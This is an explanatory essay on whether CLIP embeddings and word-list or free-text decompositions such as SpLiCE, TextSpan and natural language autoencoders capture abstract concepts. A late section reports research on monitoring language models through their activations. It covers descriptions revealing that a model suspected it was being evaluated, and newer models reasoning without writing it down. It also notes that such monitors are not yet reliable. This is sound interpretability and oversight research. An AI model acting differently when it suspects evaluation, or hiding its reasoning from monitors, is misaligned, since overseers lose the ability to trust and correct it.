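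Justice is a harder case because the image encoder computes its output from the pixels. If a fair trial and an unfair one look the same, no image encoder can tell them apart. The embedding can represent symbols that people associate with justice, such as scales, gavels and robes, and any writing in the picture, but we should expect it to contain no other information about justice. An explanation that lists "justice" for a photograph of a courtroom can therefore be right about the association without implying that the model has judged anything to be just.

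### General categories

CLIP's embeddings contain at least some general categories. Goh and colleagues trained a linear ImageNet classifier on CLIP's neurons, using only about three neurons per class. The correct class was among its top five answers for 56.4% of images, which is poor by modern standards but surprisingly high for so few neurons. This was possible because the classifier could use the same neuron for many classes. It used one bird neuron for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and another neuron for guitars, violins and banjos.

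The groups resemble the hierarchy of categories in WordNet, the dictionary database from which ImageNet takes its classes, although CLIP wasn't trained on that hierarchy. Some groups don't follow it, such as the classes related to water that share a neuron. Birds look like one another, as do string instruments, so these examples don't show that CLIP represents a category such as "tool", whose members share a use but have very different shapes.

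For the historical photographs, Sebastian and colleagues measured how general each term was by counting how many levels it lies below the top of its branch in the thesaurus. Across the three collections, photographs of deeper, narrower terms tended to be more alike (a rank correlation of 0.25 between depth and visual coherence). But depth had almost no correlation with how close the label was to the photographs (0.04) or with retrieval (0.003).

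This seems to contradict the ConQA study, where concepts closer to the top of WordNet were harder to retrieve, according to Sebastian and colleagues. The queries may explain the difference. "Working class life" is general, but it also names a social situation, which may be why it is hard to retrieve. For ordinary broad categories, the evidence suggests that CLIP's embeddings contain the information and match it to text about as well as they do for narrow categories, but the images are grouped less tightly around the word.

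### Relations and physical laws

Relations depend on which object has which role, and the evidence that CLIP uses them to match images with text is weak. Zhao, Wang and colleagues made heatmaps for phrases such as "red object" and "left object" on 50 images from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solids. They compared each heatmap with the outlines of the objects that fitted the phrase.

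| Kind of word | Cosine similarity between heatmap and correct objects |
|---|---|
| Colour | 0.67 |
| Shape | 0.60 |
| Material | 0.58 |
| Size | 0.46 |
| Location | 0.28 |

The order of the scores is informative, but their absolute values need a baseline. Suppose a heatmap highlights every object equally, whatever the first word is. Its cosine similarity with the correct outlines is the square root of their share of the objects' total area, or 0.71 if they cover half of it and 0.5 if they cover a quarter. CLEVR has only two materials and two sizes, so this heatmap would score roughly 0.7 on those words, more than CLIP did. CLEVR has eight colours, so the correct objects usually cover a much smaller share, and CLIP's 0.67 for colour is a real success. Actual heatmaps also spill into the background, which lowers their scores, so this baseline is somewhat too high, but only colour clearly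 beats it.

A second test avoids the problem. The researchers compared heatmaps for "sphere" and "left sphere" and found no difference. They also found that, for 60 MSCOCO photographs, the heatmap for a verb and a noun together was almost the sum of their separate heatmaps (a cosine similarity of 0.98). For "stand on sheep", in a picture where nobody was standing on a sheep, CLIP highlighted the sheep. If CLIP treats whole sentences this way, "a man feeding a sheep" and "a sheep feeding a man" would highlight much the same regions.

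All of these tests go through the text encoder, so they can't distinguish an image embedding that lacks the objects' positions from a text encoder that ignores the word "left". A linear probe trained to predict which of two objects is on the left from the image embedding alone could separate the two explanations. Until someone runs that test, it is safest to say that CLIP doesn't match spatial relations to text, and that its image embeddings may also represent them weakly.

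A physical law such as gravity applies in almost every photograph, so representing it would not help CLIP match images with captions. CLIP might benefit from representing visible situations in which gravity matters, such as a falling cup or a person floating in a spacecraft, because people mention those in captions. An explanation might then list "falling" or "weightless" even if the embedding contains no general rule about how unsupported objects move.

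A convincing probe would need pictures that differ in the physics and little else. For a still-image encoder, these could be pairs of towers made from the same blocks, one stable and one about to collapse. The test should use shapes and colours that the probe didn't see in training; otherwise it could just learn that tall towers fall. For a video encoder, the pairs could be clips in which an object behind a screen either reappears or vanishes. Success would show that the encoder represents some consequences of physical laws, but not that it represents the laws themselves, which also cover cases the probe didn't test, such as pendulums.

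The heatmap experiments and the emotion neurons are not evidence for or against this kind of knowledge. CLIP's training objective gives us a reason to expect that its image embeddings contain at most some typical situations in which the laws apply, not the laws themselves.

### Drawings and silhouettes

CLIP handles drawings of familiar subjects well. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of the character, spiders, and the written word "spider". They called such neurons multimodal, after neurons in the human brain that respond to a famous person's photograph, portrait and name. In an earlier network, Inception, a person-detecting neuron did not respond significantly to drawn faces.

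Spider-Man has a standard costume, though, and the web contains many captioned drawings of him. A better test of abstraction is a figure that people have never seen but can still interpret. *TRACE* (Bingham, 2026) used tangrams, which are black silhouettes made from the same seven pieces. In an earlier experiment on conversation, one person had described a tangram to a partner, who had to pick it out of twelve. *TRACE* gave several models the first message from each of 991 trials in which a pair was discussing a figure for the first time, such as "spy vs. spy guy walking with a flag".

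| Matcher | Correct figure chosen from twelve |
|---|---|
| Chance | 8.3% |
| OpenCLIP models | 15.0–15.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 17.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.2% |
| SigLIP, base size | 31.9% |
| SigLIP, large size | 39.5% |
| People, from the first message alone | about 77% |

Adding phrases such as "a black tangram silhouette of" to the descriptions lowered CLIP's accuracy by 5 to 6 points. Bingham suggests that the shared wording made the descriptions' embeddings more alike. Comparing each description with four rotations of every figure also lowered accuracy. A second set of 1,013 tangrams gave similar results when the models chose among twelve figures (20.6% for ViT-B/32 and 25.3% for ViT-L/14), so the low scores don't depend on the original twelve shapes. Both models did slightly worse on shapes that people named less consistently.

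Accuracy varied widely between models, which matters when applying these findings to current systems. The large SigLIP model was right more than twice as often as CLIP's ViT-B/32, although both train on the same kind of image-text matching. The two models differ in training objective, resolution and data, and Bingham didn't separate the effects of these differences. Bingham also didn't test SigLIP 2.

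The messages are informal and full of metaphor, so part of the failure probably comes from the text encoder. Bingham's method suggests that the image encoder is weak too. It sends the message to an image search engine, takes seven of the pictures, and compares their shapes with the tangrams using a classical technique that involves no trained network. It did as well as the large SigLIP model and better than every CLIP model. The search engine gave it extra information, but CLIP and SigLIP did no better when they compared the same retrieved pictures with the figures. That comparison doesn't require interpreting the message, so CLIP's embeddings of the silhouettes seem to contain little information about what the shapes stand for.

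## Whether a list of short phrases can express an abstract concept

CLIP's image embeddings contain some abstract information, such as how pleasant people find a room, but a list of words can leave it out. SpLiCE represents an embedding as a sum of word embeddings with positive weights. The vocabulary may lack the concept, the sum doesn't record which words belong together, positive weights can't express absence, and the solver mostly picks nouns. Free text written by a language model avoids these four problems, but the language model may add content that the embedding lacks.

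### Concepts without an entry

SpLiCE's vocabulary contains only one- and two-word entries, so its lists can't include "conservation of energy". Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest learning a dictionary that includes longer phrases. Until then, a user can add a phrase by hand. TextSpan uses whole sentences, but its pool of general descriptions is unlikely to include specialised ideas.

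An abstract word on a list may also have a concrete meaning. In SpLiCE's results for ImageNet's face powder class, the fifth most common concept was "benefit". Bhalla and colleagues checked the pictures and found that Benefit is a cosmetics brand whose name appears in them. SpLiCE's words come from web captions, so anyone who finds "justice" or "harmony" on a list should first check the pictures for a brand name or a sign.

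### What belongs to what

Suppose "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" have perpendicular embeddings, and a picture's embedding is the sum of the embeddings of the colors and shapes in it. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere then has the embedding "red" + "cube" + "blue" + "sphere". A picture of a blue cube and a red sphere has the same embedding, so SpLiCE gives both the same list.

Two-word phrases don't necessarily help. If the embedding of "red cube" is the scaled sum of "red" and "cube", and the other phrases work the same way, then "red cube" plus "blue sphere" equals "blue cube" plus "red sphere". Both lists fit equally well and have the same total weight, so the solver's objective doesn't favor the correct one. SpLiCE's pruning would discard all four phrases. A phrase is useful only if its embedding differs from the scaled sum of its words' embeddings.

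Relations between two objects need even more entries. With 10,000 nouns and 10 relations such as "on" and "behind", there are one billion possible phrases. At 512 numbers each, their embeddings would take about 2 terabytes. Even this vocabulary would fail if the text encoder gave "dog on chair" and "chair on dog" nearly the same embedding.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem lies in the geometry of the shared space. They start from the requirement that the embedding of a picture with two objects should be close to the embeddings of both objects and far from those of all others. If the embeddings of all the objects add up to roughly zero, the best position for the picture is the sum of the two objects' embeddings, scaled to length 1.

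They then add attributes. A red car should still be close to other cars, so its embedding is mostly the "car" embedding plus a small amount *p* of the text embedding for "red". The amount depends only on the angle between the object and the attribute. If "red" is equally close to "car" and "ball", *p* is the same for both, and likewise for the amount *q* of "black". For objects *x* and *y* and attributes *a* and *b*, this gives

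$$\mathbf{i}(x_a, y_b) \;\propto\; (1-\delta)\bigl(\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)\bigr) + p\,\mathbf{t}(a) + q\,\mathbf{t}(b) \;\propto\; \mathbf{i}(x_b, y_a)$$

where **i** stands for image embeddings, **t** for text embeddings and δ for a small number. A red car with a black ball therefore has the same embedding as a black car with a red ball.

Kang and colleagues conclude that no CLIP-like space can represent both the contents of a picture and the pairing of attributes with objects, but their proof doesn't establish this. It assumes that the embedding takes the best possible position, while their condition requires only that a picture be closer to the words for its objects than to other words. Let *x*, *y*, *z* and *u* be perpendicular vectors of length 1, where *x*, *y* and *z* stand for objects. One pairing could have the embedding 0.7*x* + 0.7*y* + 0.14*u* and the other 0.7*x* + 0.7*y*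 − 0.14*u*. Both have a similarity of 0.7 with each of their objects and 0 with *z*, but their similarity to each other is 0.96, so the two pairings still have different embeddings.

However, the argument applies almost directly to SpLiCE, because SpLiCE rebuilds each embedding as a weighted sum. If the encoder did record the pairing in a direction like *u*, a list of single words would leave that direction in the unexplained remainder.

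Kang and colleagues also tested several models. Their own method computes the similarities between the vectors of every image patch and every word, instead of comparing two final embeddings. A small network then scores the resulting map. They trained this network on about 20,000 examples without changing CLIP's ViT-B/16. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Chance | CLIP, final embeddings | CLIP, map of patches and words |
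|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes and objects, CLEVR | 25 | 20.2 | 39.9 |
| Attributes and objects, Natural Colors | 50 | 63.1 | 95.7 |
| Spatial relations, WhatsUp | 25 | 30.5 | 63.7 |
| Location and relations, COCO | 50 | 48.9 | 72.4 |
| Negation, NegBench on COCO | 25 | 41.5 | 48.6 |

CLIP scored close to chance on CLEVR and both spatial tests with the final embeddings. The higher scores with the maps suggest that the patch and word vectors contain information that comparing final embeddings misses. Training on deliberately similar wrong captions probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because NegCLIP, which was fine-tuned on such captions, scored only 21.8% on CLEVR and 33.2% on WhatsUp when Kang and colleagues compared its final embeddings.

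The result suggests that a user who needs to know which object is red can compare the heatmaps for "red" and "cube" instead of relying on a single list for the whole picture. This works for colours because they have a location in the image. The heatmaps won't show whether the cube supports the sphere, because two overlapping or neighbouring regions don't determine which object supports the other.

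The text encoder has trouble with pairings too. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026, *TIE*) examined prompts such as "a brown boat and a blue cat" in the text encoders used by image generators. They measured how similar each attribute word's final vector was to that of its own object and to that of the other object, and the two sets of similarities overlapped substantially. Attention in the encoder's first layer separated right pairs from wrong ones almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.980 in one encoder, where 0.5 is chance). But an attribute usually stands next to its object, and when they compared pairs at equal distances, the AUC fell to 0.634. This evidence is indirect, because SpLiCE uses one embedding per phrase rather than the vectors of single words, but it gives a reason to doubt that longer phrases would record pairings reliably.

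### Absence and opposites

Some abstract ideas are partly about what is missing. Loneliness involves the absence of other people, and weightlessness involves the absence of support. To express an absence directly, a list would need either negative weights, which SpLiCE does not allow, or entries such as "not supported".

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether CLIP's text encoder represents opposites in a usable way. They took 71 words and their antonyms from the MIT States dataset. They also put "not" in front of every word in SpLiCE's vocabulary and compared each new phrase with the original word.

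| Pair | Average cosine similarity before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| A word and its antonym | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| A word and "not" plus the word | 0.87 | 0.61 |

After centring, the CLIP embeddings of antonyms are nearly perpendicular, so a list could contain both a word and its opposite. If CLIP represented opposites as opposite directions, their cosine similarities would be close to −1. The embedding of "not X" stays close to that of "X", so if the vocabulary contained "not dog", photographs of dogs would match it well.

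The drop from 0.87 to 0.61 doesn't show that the encoder understands negation once the average is removed. Any extra word changes an embedding somewhat, and "some dog" might be just as far from "dog". Repeating the test with a neutral word in place of "not" would show whether the drop is specific to negation.

A vocabulary can still express some absences with words that describe how they look, such as "empty", "deserted", "bare" and "alone". Captions use these words, and they can take positive weights like any other entry. They probably describe an abandoned room better than a negative weight on "people" does.

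Kang and colleagues argue that a better text encoder wouldn't solve the general problem. They show that if a text and its negation must be less alike than any other pair, their vectors must point in opposite directions. But "not a dog" and "not a cat" should be more alike than "dog" and "cat", because almost everything is neither. Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the two requirements conflict. A model can be useful without satisfying both perfectly, and CLIP does score above chance on NegBench. But by this argument, negative weights can't fully account for negation.

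### A preference for nouns

Bhalla and colleagues sorted the concepts in SpLiCE's lists by part of speech and found that nouns were by far the most common on every dataset they examined, and that verbs and adjectives had smaller weights. They conclude that both CLIP and the decompositions focus on objects. They also suggest that a noun can carry the information of an adjective, since "lemon" is a shorter way to say "yellow" and "fruit".

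The penalty on the weights favors nouns that combine several concepts. "Lemon" can replace "yellow" and "fruit", just as "dog on beach" replaced "dog" and "beach" in the worked example, because the penalty is smaller for one weight than for two.

A reader who knows lemons loses nothing in this case. The substitution loses more information when the interesting part is an action or a relation, because few nouns imply that one thing is holding up another. The counts also need a baseline, because web captions contain many nouns, and so will a vocabulary built from their most frequent words. Comparing the share of nouns in the lists with their share in the vocabulary would show how much of the preference comes from the decomposition.

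### Reading an abstract idea from concrete words

A list of phrases can convey a concept without naming it. SpLiCE's most common concepts for ImageNet's dalmatians relate to dogs and to black and white spots. Bhalla and colleagues point out that these make up the idea of a dalmatian. Similarly, "gavel", "robe" and "witness" could convey a trial, and "confetti", "cake" and "balloons" a celebration.

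This is the best argument for word lists, and it fits CLIP's training, which gives the image encoder access only to visible signs. But the reader still has to infer the concept from the words. "Dogs" and "spots" suggest "dalmatian" only to someone who knows the breed, and "gavel" and "crowd" might suggest an auction as easily as a trial. Researchers could measure how well a list conveys an idea by showing people only the words and asking them to choose between ideas that share objects, such as an auction and a trial.

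If a list leaves out roles, such as who is feeding whom, readers also can't work them out from background knowledge when the unusual case is the true one.

### Mood phrases in TextSpan's labels

TextSpan's lists for attention heads seem to contain abstract concepts. In the labels that Gandelsman and colleagues published for ViT-L-14, the five phrases for head 5 of layer 20 are "an image of samoa", "Urban nostalgia", "A photo with the letter K", "Image snapped in the Colorado Rockies" and "Serendipitous discovery". The lists for other heads include "Subdued moments", "Nostalgic pathways" and "Vibrant vitality".

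The description pool contains mood phrases because the prompt used to generate it gave ChatGPT "A photo that presents anger" as an example. The pool would contain them whether or not any head responds to mood, and TextSpan has to choose something from the pool for every head.

A poor match is the more likely explanation for head 5, because a letter, two places and two moods have no obvious property in common. "Serendipitous discovery" was also the fifth phrase chosen. In that round, TextSpan compares the head only with the part of the phrase that remains after removing its overlap with the first four choices, and that part may no longer have much to do with discovery.

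Head 7 of the same layer is a better candidate. Its first two descriptions are "Energetic children" and "Grumpy facial expression", and its fifth is "Subdued moments". It could respond to emotional tone, or just to faces. Photographs of empty rooms that people have rated for pleasantness, like those of Yonekura and colleagues, could distinguish the two. If the head's output predicted ratings for both rooms and faces, it would be responding to something more abstract than facial expression. A researcher would also need to show that a randomly chosen head from the same layer predicts the ratings less well.

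### Decoding a vector into free text

A language model can describe a vector in whole sentences, with relations, negations and verbs. ClipCap, a captioning system that Mokady, Hertz and Bermano published in 2021, does this for CLIP image embeddings. A small network turns the embedding into several vectors, and the language model GPT-2 processes them as the start of a sentence and generates a caption.

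A decoder that turns an embedding into a sentence can write "a red cube beside a blue sphere", which a list can't express. But if the embedding doesn't record which colour goes with which shape, the sentence may pair them wrongly, because two pictures with the same embedding must get the same distribution of captions. A decoder also learns what captions usually mention, so it may add a saddle when describing a horse or a smile when describing a birthday. These additions are harder to notice in a fluent sentence than in a list of words.

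The most developed version of the idea concerns language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an activation (an internal vector of the model) with two copies of the model it came from:

1. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a short description.
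2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the error small.

Before this training, both copies learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of those summaries, so its descriptions remain readable English even though the reconstruction objective doesn't require it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues contrast their method with those that express a vector as a weighted sum of terms from a fixed vocabulary, as SpLiCE does.

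On three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 30% to 40% after the summaries alone. The descriptions covered abstract content that no list of short phrases could express. In some test conversations, the model suspected it was being evaluated, according to the descriptions, though it hadn't written this anywhere. This suspicion appeared in the descriptions more often for evaluations than for real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

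They also tested a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time.

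Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not the description is true. For example, if a decoder wrote "Tuesday" for every harbour and "Wednesday" for every forest, a reconstructor could learn this code and rebuild the vectors well. The penalty on style discourages such codes, but it doesn't ensure that a fluent description is true.

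They also offer a weaker reading of the evidence about evaluations. A state that recorded only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way as a belief about being tested. The edited descriptions are similarly ambiguous. They show that the state affects the model's choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. This is a fair limit on the claims about abstract concepts. It matters less for the rabbit, because the description named a specific word and the edit changed that word in the output.

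Other results support the distinction between identifying a vector and describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar decoder by Chalnev. The decoder's texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. The texts therefore omitted or obscured properties that a simple classifier could find.

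The same paper cites Anurin's finding that openly released natural language autoencoders mostly summarise the input, often with invented quotations. Another model's reconstructor could use their descriptions, but it lost roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. That is some evidence that the descriptions are not a private code like "Tuesday", but it also suggests that much of a description is about the input text and would be the same for any model that read it.

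Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions tend to get the theme right but invent specifics. For example, one named a king the text never mentioned, though the dynasty was correct. Claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more often true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of false claims doesn't fall with training. This is a serious weakness for abstract concepts, because a reader can check whether a text mentions a king but has no similar way to check a claim about what a model suspects.

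Free text can also lose the relation between concepts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) generates descriptions of activations built as analogies, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should lead to "queen". The descriptions mostly named the target and rarely mentioned the subtracted word, so a reader would learn the result but not the comparison that produced it.

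Controls can show where the content of a description comes from. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the objection that a decoder could rewrite the text around an activation without using the activation. A user can test this by giving the decoder an activation from a different text. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which uses one decoder for several models, removes parts of its system to see what each contributes. The small adapter that passes in the activation supplied the factual content, while training the decoder mainly improved how it carried out the task.

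Anthropic, the company behind Claude, already relies to some extent on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why the company's interpretability team now puts less effort into a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may no longer reveal a problem. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and the company runs monitors based on these tools in production. Lindsey adds that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful even if its descriptions only prompt an investigation, but an explanation of an embedding has to be true.

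A natural language autoencoder for CLIP could use CLIP's own text encoder as the reconstructor, which would keep the meanings of words fixed. But that encoder gives "dog" and "not dog" similar embeddings, so the reward would barely drop if a description got the negation wrong. A separately trained reconstructor might do better, but only for distinctions that the image embedding contains.

### Testing one concept

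A user can find out why an abstract concept is missing from SpLiCE's lists by using a few probes. For instability, the user can reuse the earlier test for physical laws, which has matched pairs of stable and unstable block towers.

1. **Probe the embedding.** Train a linear probe to separate stable from unstable towers. Also train one on simple measurements such as height. If that probe does as well, the pairs are badly matched. If the linear probe on the embedding fails, try a small nonlinear network. Success there would mean that the embedding contains the property but has no single direction for it, so a weighted list is the wrong format.
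2. **Split the embedding.** Run SpLiCE and keep the entries that the explanation will show. Then fit their weights again without the penalty. The weighted sum is the reconstruction, and the rest of the centred embedding is the remainder.
3. **Probe both parts.** Train a new linear probe on the reconstruction and another on the remainder.
4. **Add the phrase.** Put "about to collapse" in the vocabulary, along with a few paraphrases, and run SpLiCE again.

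Step 2 needs the second fit because the penalty shrinks every weight. For the photograph of the dog on the beach, at (0.8, 0.6), SpLiCE gave "dog" 0.6 and "beach" 0.4. The remainder was (0.2, 0.2), which still contained some of both. A probe on that remainder could detect a dog, and the user would wrongly conclude that the list had missed it. Without the penalty, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6 and there is no remainder.

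The probes in steps 1 and 3 can give five results.

| Embedding | Reconstruction | Remainder | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The embedding has no linear information about the concept, so new words won't help |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | The listed words express the concept as a pattern; the probe's weights show which words matter |
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | The list leaves the concept out; go on to step 4 |
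| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The words capture part of the concept or something correlated with it |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The two parts are informative only together, or the probes need more pictures |

For step 4, the user can predict, before running the solver again, whether the phrase will enter a list. It enters if the dot product of its centred embedding with SpLiCE's original remainder (the one from before the second fit) is larger than the penalty. In the beach example, "seaside" at (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of 0.28 with the remainder (0.2, 0.2), above the penalty of 0.2, and "seaside" did join the list.

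What matters is the difference between the two kinds of tower:

- If the phrase enters the lists of unstable towers and rarely those of stable ones, the vocabulary had a gap and the phrase fills it.
- If it enters both about equally often, the text encoder has matched the phrase to towers in general.
- If it enters neither, its embedding is too far from the image direction for instability, or other entries already cover what it would add.

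*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar check for language models. It keeps the candidate phrases fixed and swaps the activation to see whether the ranking changes. The pairs of towers provide the same check for CLIP, because only the picture changes.

Suppose the probes score 82% on the embedding, 54% on the reconstruction and 79% on the remainder, where 50% is chance. The list leaves instability out. The user adds "about to collapse" to the vocabulary, and it appears for 31% of the unstable towers and 29% of the stable ones, so it doesn't distinguish them. The user can then subtract the average embedding of the stable towers from that of the unstable ones and add the resulting direction to the vocabulary, named by hand. If, among towers made of unfamiliar shapes, that entry appears mainly for the unstable ones, the image encoder represents instability, at least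 in block towers, and the text encoder's embedding of "about to collapse" doesn't match that representation.
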